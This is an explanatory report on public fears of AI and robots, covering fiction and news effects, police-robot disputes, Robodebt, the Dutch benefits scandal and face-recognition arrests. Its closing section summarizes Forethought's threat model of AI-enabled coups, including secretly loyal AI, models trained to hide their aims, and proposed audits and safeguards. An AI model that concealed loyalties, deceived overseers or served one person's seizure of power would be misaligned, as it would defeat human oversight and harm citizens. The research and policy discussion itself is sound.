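People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers randomized the order of the questions, but they couldn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen. Like the Chapman correlation, the difference between fans and everyone else therefore doesn't establish that watching science fiction caused the opposition.

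Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment can't show this because it only tested the effect of reminding people of the films. If nearly every American already knows the story of the *Terminator*, mentioning it again would change little, even if the story had been frightening people for decades. Testing the effect of the films themselves would require a group that had never come across them, and there may not be one.

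In one experiment, participants watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, and this was related to a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. Films can therefore make robots seem less alien, but a result from a film with a sympathetic robot doesn't show how *Terminator* affects viewers. Dystopian fiction can also affect political attitudes without featuring robots. PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence* summarizes three experiments in which such stories raised support for radical and violent political action.

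### What films give people to imagine

Films may give people images of the future without persuading them that those images will come true. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 Budapest university students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. When asked for the worst future they could imagine, many described a film, and one spoke of robots running something like a dictatorship. When they tried to imagine a very good future, most became vague or described a slightly better version of the present, with robots doing the dishes.

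Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those had brought it up themselves. The films could also influence people who had not seen them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is another reason to doubt surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, because non-viewers know the plots too.

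Very few of the students took the films as forecasts. Most thought the films exaggerated something partly true, and typically thought anything so extreme was 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. If so, robot films could make some people worry less about a takeover and leave others able to picture only the kind shown in films.

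The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and the fairness of AI decisions, often drawing on their own use of chatbots. The interviews covered only sixty young, educated people in one city, so they can't show how common these views are, but they explain how someone can talk constantly about killer robots without expecting to encounter one.

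### News and robot pictures

For most of 2020, American news about AI was more hopeful than frightening. Brewer and colleagues classified coverage from March 17 to October 2 and found that 55 percent presented AI as a source of social progress, for example in the fight against the coronavirus. Thirty-three percent presented it as a Pandora's box, meaning a technology with uncontrollable or catastrophic effects. But when members of the public described AI in their own words, more of them gave a Pandora's box answer (13 percent) than a progress answer (9 percent).

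People therefore weren't simply repeating the balance of the news. Frightening stories may be easier to remember, or the fears may have come from somewhere else. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both progress and danger, and they became more supportive of AI over the six months. On a scale from 0 to 4, the change was about 0.3 points more positive for people who followed such news nearly every day than for those who rarely did. This is a correlation, since enthusiasts read more technology news, but it fits poorly with the idea that news coverage mainly spread fear in 2020.

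Coverage has probably changed since ChatGPT was released. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that alarmist coverage often discusses existential risk, citing an analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT. Vicsek and Pinter describe a 2025 analysis by Bory and colleagues, who distinguish "strong" AI narratives, about superintelligence and conflict between humans and machines, from "weak" ones, about existing systems. Bory and colleagues argue that strong narratives circulate disproportionately and draw attention from problems AI is already causing. This doesn't contradict the 2020 figures, because narratives of either kind can be hopeful or alarming.

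Pictures may matter as much as the text. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrate quite harmless AI stories with a picture of the *Terminator* robot. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science-fiction language about killer robots to the media and independent bloggers, not to the organizations campaigning for a ban.

The evidence that such pictures influence opinion is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, people were least supportive of AI when they saw menacing images, including some from films, with text that presented AI as a Pandora's box. They were most supportive when they saw friendly robots with text about progress. The pictures and text seem to reinforce each other. Yet in the British survey, people from lower socioeconomic groups were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than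 humans (39 percent, versus 47 percent of others). Cave and colleagues found this surprising, given how much tabloids emphasize the idea.

### Headlines about extinction

The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories about AI come from science fiction and distract the public from what AI can do now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so only the content would differ between groups.

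Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These small changes are causal evidence that news can strengthen the belief behind the fear of takeover. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

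Reading about existential risk did not consistently make participants worry less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Whatever they had read, they considered these harms more likely than catastrophe. The paper's title is a bit too confident, though, because in the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such effect. All three experiments measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, but critics who talk about distraction may also mean the effects of years of coverage, or what politicians spend their time on.

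Believing in a danger may not lead people to do much about it either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They report, based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, that concern rises more readily over jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers include campaign and communications staff, who have a professional interest in which messages work.

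### Warnings from AI leaders

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the statement, and 70 percent did. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with it.

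The 70 percent doesn't show that the warning persuaded anyone. The Chapman and British surveys show that the fear existed before the statement, and it is easy to agree with a call to reduce the risk of extinction. Later warnings had no obvious effect on answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life, but that question isn't about extinction, so people's beliefs about extinction could have changed without affecting their answers.

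The Harvard event in March 2026 gives more detail on how a warning affects an audience. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed his argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

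*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the audience's mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and that 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean is a better measure of how much opinion changed, because people chose between seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to another.

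People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts. Newcomers had probably heard fewer of the arguments before, and they may also have been more inclined to go along with the speaker.

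Without a control group, it's impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a hall with a persuasive speaker and then answering the same question again. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A skeptical audience might have changed its views less, or in the other direction. A fairer test of the influence of AI leaders would give randomly chosen people the same warning, attributed to an AI executive, an academic or no one. Neither the polls nor the Harvard survey did this.

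### Dread, unfamiliarity and amplification

Psychologists who study risk have long known that people don't judge a danger only by how many deaths it causes. Dread and unfamiliarity also matter a great deal. Dread is strongest when a danger seems uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is greatest when a danger is new, hard to observe and poorly understood even by scientists. Many people are more nervous on a plane than in the car on the way to the airport, partly because as passengers they can do nothing to prevent a crash.

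The idea of machines in power is well suited to producing dread. A robot army that ignored its commanders would be catastrophic, and nobody would have chosen to live with it. People also dread what they feel helpless to change. In the British survey, 61.8 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many said that nobody would ask them or that the technology would develop regardless. A faulty benefits program produces less dread because it harms people one at a time and out of sight. This would explain why participants in the Royal Society's study feared household robots more than predictive policing.

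Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation. Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* attributes most technology fears in the Chapman survey to fear of the unknown, and less educated people were slightly more afraid of robots. But openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition to autonomous weapons was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Acceptance of AI has also fallen since chatbots became familiar. Experience may make the technology less mysterious while giving people better reasons to worry about it.

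A third idea, the social amplification of risk, is that public concern can grow far beyond the original harm or stay far below it, because journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on some dangers and ignore others. San Francisco's 2022 vote on armed police robots became international news before any such robot had hurt anyone in the city, while software errors that affect thousands of benefit claims may get only local coverage. In the American panel, science fiction was associated with growing opposition to AI mainly among people who often talked about technology. This is a small hint that conversation amplifies concern, but the researchers didn't record what anyone said.

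### Experience of the state and of companies

A rival view is that people don't need films to be afraid of machines in power, because they already know how governments and companies treat them. Many answers in the British survey fit this view. People wrote that "politicians and business never listen" and that companies would go ahead whatever the public thought. In Young and Carpenter's survey, few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opinion of autonomous weapons in their own words, and most gave moral or practical reasons. The military's opposition to these weapons also fits this view, since soldiers know better than most people how weapons fail.

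Experiments also support this view, finding that people judge the same kind of AI differently depending on which institution uses it. Dreksler and colleagues' review of opinion research supports it as well, since it found low to middling trust in governments and technology companies. Zhang, however, listed the effect of an institution's reputation on trust in AI among the main questions for future research.

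Differences between groups are harder to interpret. In the American panel, Black and Hispanic respondents were less supportive of AI than others in March 2020 and had become more negative by the fall, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and party. Over the summer there had been protests over police violence, and newspapers had also covered racial bias in face recognition. Respondents' experience of the police could explain the change, but the researchers didn't ask about it.

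People's stated reasons for an opinion are also not necessarily its source. Someone may learn from films to distrust intelligent machines and later justify the distrust with a sensible point about accountability. The Budapest students who denied any influence and then cited films show why such explanations should not be taken at face value.

Experience probably explains the fear of automated government and robot policing better than films or news do. A person who has fought a benefits office over a mistake can easily imagine the same office with software and nobody to call. Someone who has lived under an abusive police force can see the danger of giving it obedient robots without having watched a film about them. But nobody has experienced a takeover by machines, so people who fear one must rely on stories, arguments and analogies. Films show them what a takeover might look like, and headlines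 can make the danger seem somewhat more real, at least for a few minutes.

People may also fear AI in a job because they think it lacks something the job requires. Dong, Conway and their colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including judges, doctors and managers. They predicted differences in fear between countries from the psychological traits people thought a job required and how far they thought AI could have them. On this account, people who believe that judging takes qualities a machine doesn't have can fear a robot judge without having seen one in a film or had a bad experience in court.

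## Cases of police robots and automated government decisions

In late 2022, San Francisco gave its police permission to kill people with robots in extreme circumstances, then withdrew it a week later. Those robots had never attacked anyone. At the time, Australia and the Netherlands were still dealing with the damage from benefit programs that had wrongly pushed people into debt, including hundreds of thousands in Australia. These cases only partly support the conclusion that people protest against robots they can see and overlook software that does more harm.

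### How San Francisco came to vote on lethal robots

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), a law on military equipment, led to the vote. It requires a police department to get approval from its local governing body, usually an elected one, to buy such equipment or keep using it. The law covers remotely piloted vehicles, including ordinary bomb-disposal robots. The governing body may approve an item only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.

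The list uses the term "remotely piloted", so it doesn't clearly cover an unarmed robot that patrols on its own. A city can add other equipment to the list, but it has to identify that equipment first.

San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them working. The department's first draft policy didn't address whether robots could use force. According to Mission Local (2022), a local news site, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft, added a sentence forbidding robots to use force against anyone. A week later the police replaced it with one allowing robots to use deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. Peskin said he accepted the change because the department had argued that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

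On November 29 the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that police first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that they couldn't subdue the person any other way. Only three senior officers, including the chief, could give the order.

In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to fit its robots with guns. A robot could, however, carry an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed person was hiding, and the blast could disorient, injure or kill that person. The dispute was about how people in power use machines, since officers would have steered the robots throughout and no program would have decided whom to kill.

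### The protests and the reversal

On December 5, protesters gathered outside City Hall with the three supervisors who had voted no. KQED's *Critics of SF's 'Killer Robot' Policy Urge Supervisors to Rescind Approval* (2022) reports dozens of protesters, while a press release from Supervisor Dean Preston, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, reports more than 100. Some carried signs reading "We all saw that movie... No Killer Robots". Forty-four community groups signed a letter against the policy, according to EFF, a digital-rights organization. Opponents also complained that the police had not given the public the 30 days' notice the state law requires.

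The board's second vote on a measure is usually a formality, but Supervisor Gordon Mar announced that he regretted voting yes and would change his vote. He objected to making state violence "more remote, distanced, and less human". He had already lost his bid for re-election, as 48 Hills, another local news site, had pointed out, so fear of angry voters can't easily explain his change of mind.

On December 6 the board banned lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to committee. The Associated Press story in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) describes a unanimous vote, while the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* describes an 8–3 vote in which five supervisors switched sides. Both may be right if the board first voted 8–3 to add the ban and then passed the whole policy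 unanimously. Fortune's full headline also mentions robots that would "patrol the streets", which nobody had proposed.

The final text, in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), reads, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This is narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which ruled out all force against people. The policy still lists two pan disrupters, devices that attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspected bomb. It groups them with door-breaching tools, whose authorized uses include encounters with barricaded suspects. Police could perhaps argue that a robot breaching a door isn't using deadly force, even if someone is standing behind it.

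### Two objections and the police case

The film references and the civil-liberties argument appeared at the same protest, but they are separate objections. The machines in the *Terminator* films choose to kill, whereas a trained officer controlled everything San Francisco's robots did. If the film comparison had been the only objection, the department could have answered it by pointing out this difference. Mayor London Breed gave roughly that answer when she told KQED that the robots were "not trained to shoot people" and that there was a lot of misinformation.

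That answer doesn't address the argument about remote force, which assumes that a human controls the robot. In *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2022) argues that police will inevitably overuse force if they can apply it from a distance at no risk to themselves. He also thinks they will use it more carelessly and hit people they didn't mean to. An operator sees the scene through a camera, and a weak or hacked signal can make the robot harder to control.

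Stanley adds that the law rarely corrects such mistakes, noting that more than 98 percent of police shootings since 2013 led to no criminal charges. The groups that signed the letter also worried about who would suffer, citing figures that show San Francisco police were 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people, relative to population, between 2013 and 2021.

Police Chief William Scott argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his officers needed a last resort to save lives. If a gunman barricaded himself in a building and kept firing at people outside, officers who stormed the building might die, and a police sniper might have no clear shot. A robot could reach him without putting another officer in danger. The department also cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, though 48 Hills objected that a robot would have been useless against a gunman high up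 in a hotel.

Distance could also reduce violence. Officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives, and someone operating a robot from around the corner can safely wait. There is very little evidence on whether this outweighs the temptation to use force more readily. By 2022, American police had killed one person with a robot, in 2016. That suggests restraint, but few departments had explicit permission to use robots this way, so it doesn't show what they would do if they had it.

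A 2018 case in Maine provides some evidence of carelessness. Police meant to use a robot to place a small charge that would knock down an outside wall of a house, but the explosion brought down the roof instead. After the blast, police shot the man inside twice. He survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit. However, the mistake seems to have been in the explosives, so officers placing the charge by hand might have made it too.

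Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told the AP that police often have better options than a robot when they need to use lethal force, because bombs can injure other people and damage buildings.

Stanley accepts that science fiction has primed people to find robot dogs spooky, but argues that the fear still matters because some police departments use military equipment to intimidate people. A frightening robot at a demonstration could keep people at home even if it is unarmed. He also accuses the police of fantasy, calling their hypothetical emergencies "movie-plot scenarios".

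### Dallas, Oakland, New York and Dubai

The only killing happened in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, officers sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and set them off near him, killing him. The Texas Tribune (2016) quoted Police Chief David Brown as saying, "We saw no other option," and reported that experts knew of no earlier case in the United States. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and Brown received wide praise.

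San Francisco's plan met far more resistance than the killing in Dallas, although one of San Francisco's robots was the same model as the one used there. People may find it easier to accept a last resort against a man who has just killed five officers than standing permission for unforeseeable cases. The political climate had also changed after the 2020 protests over police violence. The two cities differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which explanation matters more.

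Oakland's police went further than San Francisco's by considering robots armed with guns. The Intercept (2022) reports that officials discussed the robots and the pan disrupter at a September meeting of the city's police commission. The police acknowledged that they could load the device with live rounds in an emergency. In October they dropped the idea and settled for pepper spray. The department attributes the decision to further talks with the chief and his executive team, according to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*. Har and Lauer attribute it to public backlash, and Mission Local reports that the police hoped to return to the idea later.

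New York police leased an unarmed robot dog made by Boston Dynamics in 2020. City & State New York (2023) reports that its use in a public housing building caused a fierce backlash, and the department ended the contract early in 2021. Critics called the robot creepy and dystopian, but a police official also mentioned objections to militarization and to how the police treat low-income neighborhoods, according to CBS News.

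Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot dog back in April 2023, saying that "a few loud people" had opposed it. Two months later, Legal Aid Society lawyers said in *Legal Aid Calls on Watchdogs to Investigate Adams Administrations Rollout* (2023) that the public "clearly does not want this dystopian robot", and argued that the police had broken a city law on disclosing surveillance technology. Both sides claimed to know what New Yorkers wanted, but protests don't measure opinion across the city.

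In 2017, Dubai introduced a wheeled, human-shaped police robot and talked of making a quarter of its force robotic by 2030. The robot greeted people in public places and had a touchscreen on its chest for reporting crimes and paying fines. It was more like a moving information kiosk than an officer. The lack of well-known protests is weak evidence of how residents felt, because the United Arab Emirates tightly restricts public protest.

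### Police robots in 2025 and 2026

San Francisco's ban was still in the police department's published policy in 2026, and the department's ground robots now attract little attention. According to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects during dangerous operations and searches. They used the other ground robots only for training, and the department recorded no injuries or complaints.

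Drones have become much more common. The same department deployed them about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, including training flights. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters had approved Proposition E, a ballot measure that loosened restrictions on police drones and surveillance cameras. The measure didn't concern armed robots, but its approval suggests that the 2022 protest may not reflect the city's opinion of police technology in general.

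Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg in late 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical police units in the United States and Canada were using its robot dog. In April 2025, Thai police displayed a humanlike robot at a New Year festival. Its cameras were supposed to recognize wanted people and alert human officers. Such a robot is mostly face-recognition software installed in a body, and the software could identify the wrong person.

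### Albania's AI minister

Albania came closest to giving a machine a senior government office, at least on paper. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents through the government's online portal.

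Diella has no legal power of its own. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Opposition members protested loudly when a speech by Diella was played in parliament, and critics asked who would check its decisions.

Judging by reports from 2025, Diella has been a chatbot and has done much less than its ministerial title suggests. The reports describe the portal assistant, the speech and Rama's announcement of 83 further assistants for his party's members of parliament, but they give no example of a public contract that Diella awarded by itself.

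The state agency that developed Diella also buys technology for the government, and in December 2025 its director was put under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but a program can't remove corruption from procurement if officials can quietly change its criteria or the information it receives.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt was a simpler program that used ordinary arithmetic and no AI, but it did far more damage. From 2016, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The program divided a person's yearly income from tax office records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

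Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The program averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid that amount each fortnight while she was on benefits. The government demanded money back from people in this position unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

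Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for records. Now the recipients had to find the evidence, and the department sent letters far faster than staff could have checked the cases.

In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way had no proper legal basis. Because the program did what its designers intended, the main remedy was for officials to heed the legal advice and stop, rather than to make the algorithm more accurate.

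### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. It could demand a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell into severe debt.

Unlike Robodebt, this case involved a form of AI. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score how likely an application was to be wrong, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials reviewing these cases weren't told why the model had given a high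 score. This left them with little means of correcting the software.

The model was only part of the problem. Human investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and people interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could ruin a family financially. The parliamentary inquiry *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Without the model, the authority would probably have ruined fewer immigrant families, but would still have ruined many people.

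### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face recognition is clearly AI, and the known wrongful arrests involving it usually happen in the same way. Police start with a poor image of a suspect, often from a security camera. The software returns the most similar faces in its database, whether or not the suspect's is among them. Police then put one of those faces in a photo lineup, and a witness picks it.

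The witness's choice does not independently confirm the software's match. The software has searched a huge number of photos for someone who resembles the suspect, so a witness is quite likely to pick that person even if he is innocent.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. They held him for about 30 hours. The person who picked him out of the lineup hadn't seen the theft, only the security video. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

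Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition match. Police also may not move from a match to a lineup without other evidence linking the person to the crime. These rules address the weak point in the process, but they depend on detectives following them.

The Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, and journalists have since reported others. That is far fewer than Robodebt's 433,000, but the count is a minimum because police don't always disclose that they used face recognition. Defendants can't challenge its use if they never learn about it.

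### Whether visible robots drew more protest than harmful software

The table compares the cases by type of technology, how much harm it had done and how long the authorities took to change course.

| Case | Technology | Known harm | Time until a halt or new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's lethal-robot policy | Remotely operated robots | None | One week after approval |
| New York's robot dog | Remotely operated, unarmed robot | No known injuries | Months after it appeared in public |
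| Robodebt | Fixed arithmetic, no AI | About 433,000 people | More than three years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | AI risk score and human investigators | Tens of thousands of parents | At least six years |
| Detroit arrests | AI face recognition | At least three people | More than four years after Williams's arrest |

In these cases, opposition to robots that had hurt nobody succeeded within weeks or months, while harmful software stayed in use for years. But the table shows how quickly authorities gave way, not how much people protested. Australians were campaigning against Robodebt by early 2017, and many published their own stories online. The government knew about their complaints but continued the scheme. The software cases also eventually had larger consequences, including a royal commission and the fall of a Dutch government.

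Visibility can't fully explain even the early protests. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition, before the first wrongful arrests in Detroit became widely known, so its supervisors could worry about invisible software in advance. Most police robots also cause no public dispute. Har and Lauer report that more than 500 California police and sheriff's departments were seeking approval for their military-grade equipment, but only two cities had publicly discussed lethal robots.

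Advance disclosure may better explain why San Francisco reversed its robot policy faster than Australia ended Robodebt. California law required the city's elected supervisors to consider the policy in public before it could take effect. Opponents could read the text, knew when the vote would be held, and had eleven supervisors to persuade. People learned of their Robodebt debts through private letters, and many probably wondered at first whether they had made a mistake themselves. If Australia had needed a public vote on dividing yearly incomes by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, someone might have pointed out the error before the first letter was sent.

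The harms also differ in whether they can be undone. A robot that carries explosives can kill someone, whereas a government can at least refund money it collected on a false debt. People who protest harder against the robot may be giving more weight to the worst outcome.

These few cases can't show which explanation is right, because the robots became famous for the protests against them and the software for the enormous damage it did. The table leaves out robots that few people objected to and flawed programs that someone fixed after a few complaints. This selection would make robots look controversial and software look harmful even if there were no general link between visibility and protest.

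Protesters aren't a representative sample of the public either. Stanley takes the "near unanimous" protests as evidence that the public agrees with the ACLU, but people who like police robots have little reason to demonstrate. Chief Scott made the same mistake in the other direction when he described the 8–3 vote as proof of the people's "overwhelming support", five days before the board reversed it. Representative surveys find more distrust of robot police than enthusiasm for them, at least in Taiwan, but they don't include a question comparing an armed robot with a faulty benefits program.

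A fairer test would choose cases from lists of what governments use rather than from the news. Researchers could randomly select police robots from California's annual equipment reports and programs from the federal AI inventory, then count the complaints, protests and documented harms for each. The harms would be hard to count, and the inventory would miss programs like Robodebt, which involved no AI.

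## What researchers think could go wrong when machines hold state power

In the cases so far, people could have stopped the machine. Officers steered San Francisco's robots, and Australian officials ran Robodebt for years despite advance warnings from government lawyers. Many researchers worry about a future state in which far fewer people could refuse. Some fear the ruler who would command the machines, others fear governments that gradually stop needing their citizens, and others fear the machines themselves. Another group finds these fears too speculative and would deal first with biased or unaccountable software because it already does harm. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

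### Rulers who depend on other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on the point that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who have some power because they could refuse his orders.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained how this works during a coup. Drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh, he said soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a few important buildings and announce on the radio that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement can become true, and a tenth of the army may be enough. In an established democracy, the same tendency protects the government, because soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution.

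Elected leaders can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters until nobody can check them. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the best example. Such a leader still needs officials to carry out each step, and usually has to give them a respectable justification.

AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials if three things happened. It would have to become good enough to replace them, developers would have to build it to obey one person or a small group, and institutions would have to give it weapons or government work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one possible result, in which a dictator uses an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

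People's willingness to refuse orders may be a weaker check on state power than researchers assume. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and dictators have rarely had trouble finding people to run their prisons. But this check seems to work much better in mature democracies, where coups are very rare, and those countries would lose the most without it.

The assumption about capability is more demanding. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. In 2025 it wrote that many researchers and industry leaders considered this plausible within five or ten years, while others strongly disagreed. The robots may well take longer to develop than the software. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot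 could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1, but a lower running cost would not make a robot able to do a soldier's job.

Armies would also have good reasons to reject robots that obey a single politician. Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious and that AI won't be slavishly loyal by default, but it expects a war or competition with a rival power to push them into using robots before they have settled whose orders come first. A coup might not require a fully automated army. Davidson told AXRP that one could succeed if 10 percent of the military's AI systems took part and the rest did nothing.

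### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought calls AI that openly obeys one person or a small group "singularly loyal". Such AI could arise without any plot. Suppose an army buys combat robots during an international crisis, and the engineers train them to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority. The omission may not matter until the president gives an illegal order. He can also reasonably argue that a commander-in-chief's robots should obey him.

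A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the army or the government while working for someone else, like a human spy. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. If obedient AI systems had replaced most of the company's engineers, the chief executive could have them build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation of AI, including one that the army later bought.

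This is the most speculative part of the argument. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought says this deception is basic and easy to detect. Davidson told AXRP he doesn't know whether a hidden loyalty would survive into complicated military equipment, since armies already check for foreign tampering. But a company whose systems were far ahead of everyone else's might be the only organization able to inspect them properly.

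Exclusive access means a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. Their systems could help them plan a conventional coup, win elections or break into military networks, even if the army used no AI. The danger depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer is. If several companies stay close together, each can use its own systems to check the others'. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress and perhaps a government takeover of AI development to reduce the number of companies at the front.

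Davidson, when asked, put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He considered some of the necessary steps fairly likely and gave two others about 40 percent each. Those two multiply to 16 percent, and the remaining steps lower the result toward 10. He then wondered whether the number should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president. Nobody has data for any of these steps, so his estimate is best read as a judgment that the risk is far from negligible.

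In all these scenarios the danger comes from the machines' owner, because the machines do what the owner wants. Robot bodies matter more here than in any of the other arguments, because a coup by force needs something to occupy buildings and arrest people. An executive coup could succeed with software alone, for example if the software helped a president watch his opponents and prosecute them selectively. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With software that can search the records of every opposition candidate, a government could prosecute its opponents for minor offenses that police almost never pursue.

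### Whether the safeguards would survive a ruler

Forethought's most direct proposals concern armed machines. It says AI systems should follow the law, and no single person should be able to command enough of them for a coup. Large groups of autonomous weapons might act only after several officials approve an order, possibly with a court able to veto it. Forethought also says governments should buy from several independent developers. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's system could control a robot and another's could shut it down. More tentatively, Forethought proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens.

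To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends that outside auditors inspect AI models and the data and code used to train them. Companies should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can detect changes to it. To prevent exclusive access, companies should share most capabilities widely and tell legislators what their best systems can do. Terrorists could also use systems that can design weapons, so Forethought would limit access to those systems to several trusted bodies that can watch one another.

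A ruler strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this, but thinks some of them would be hard for a ruler to remove alone, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. One hard-to-remove safeguard it describes is a contract in which an AI company limits what the government may do with its product.

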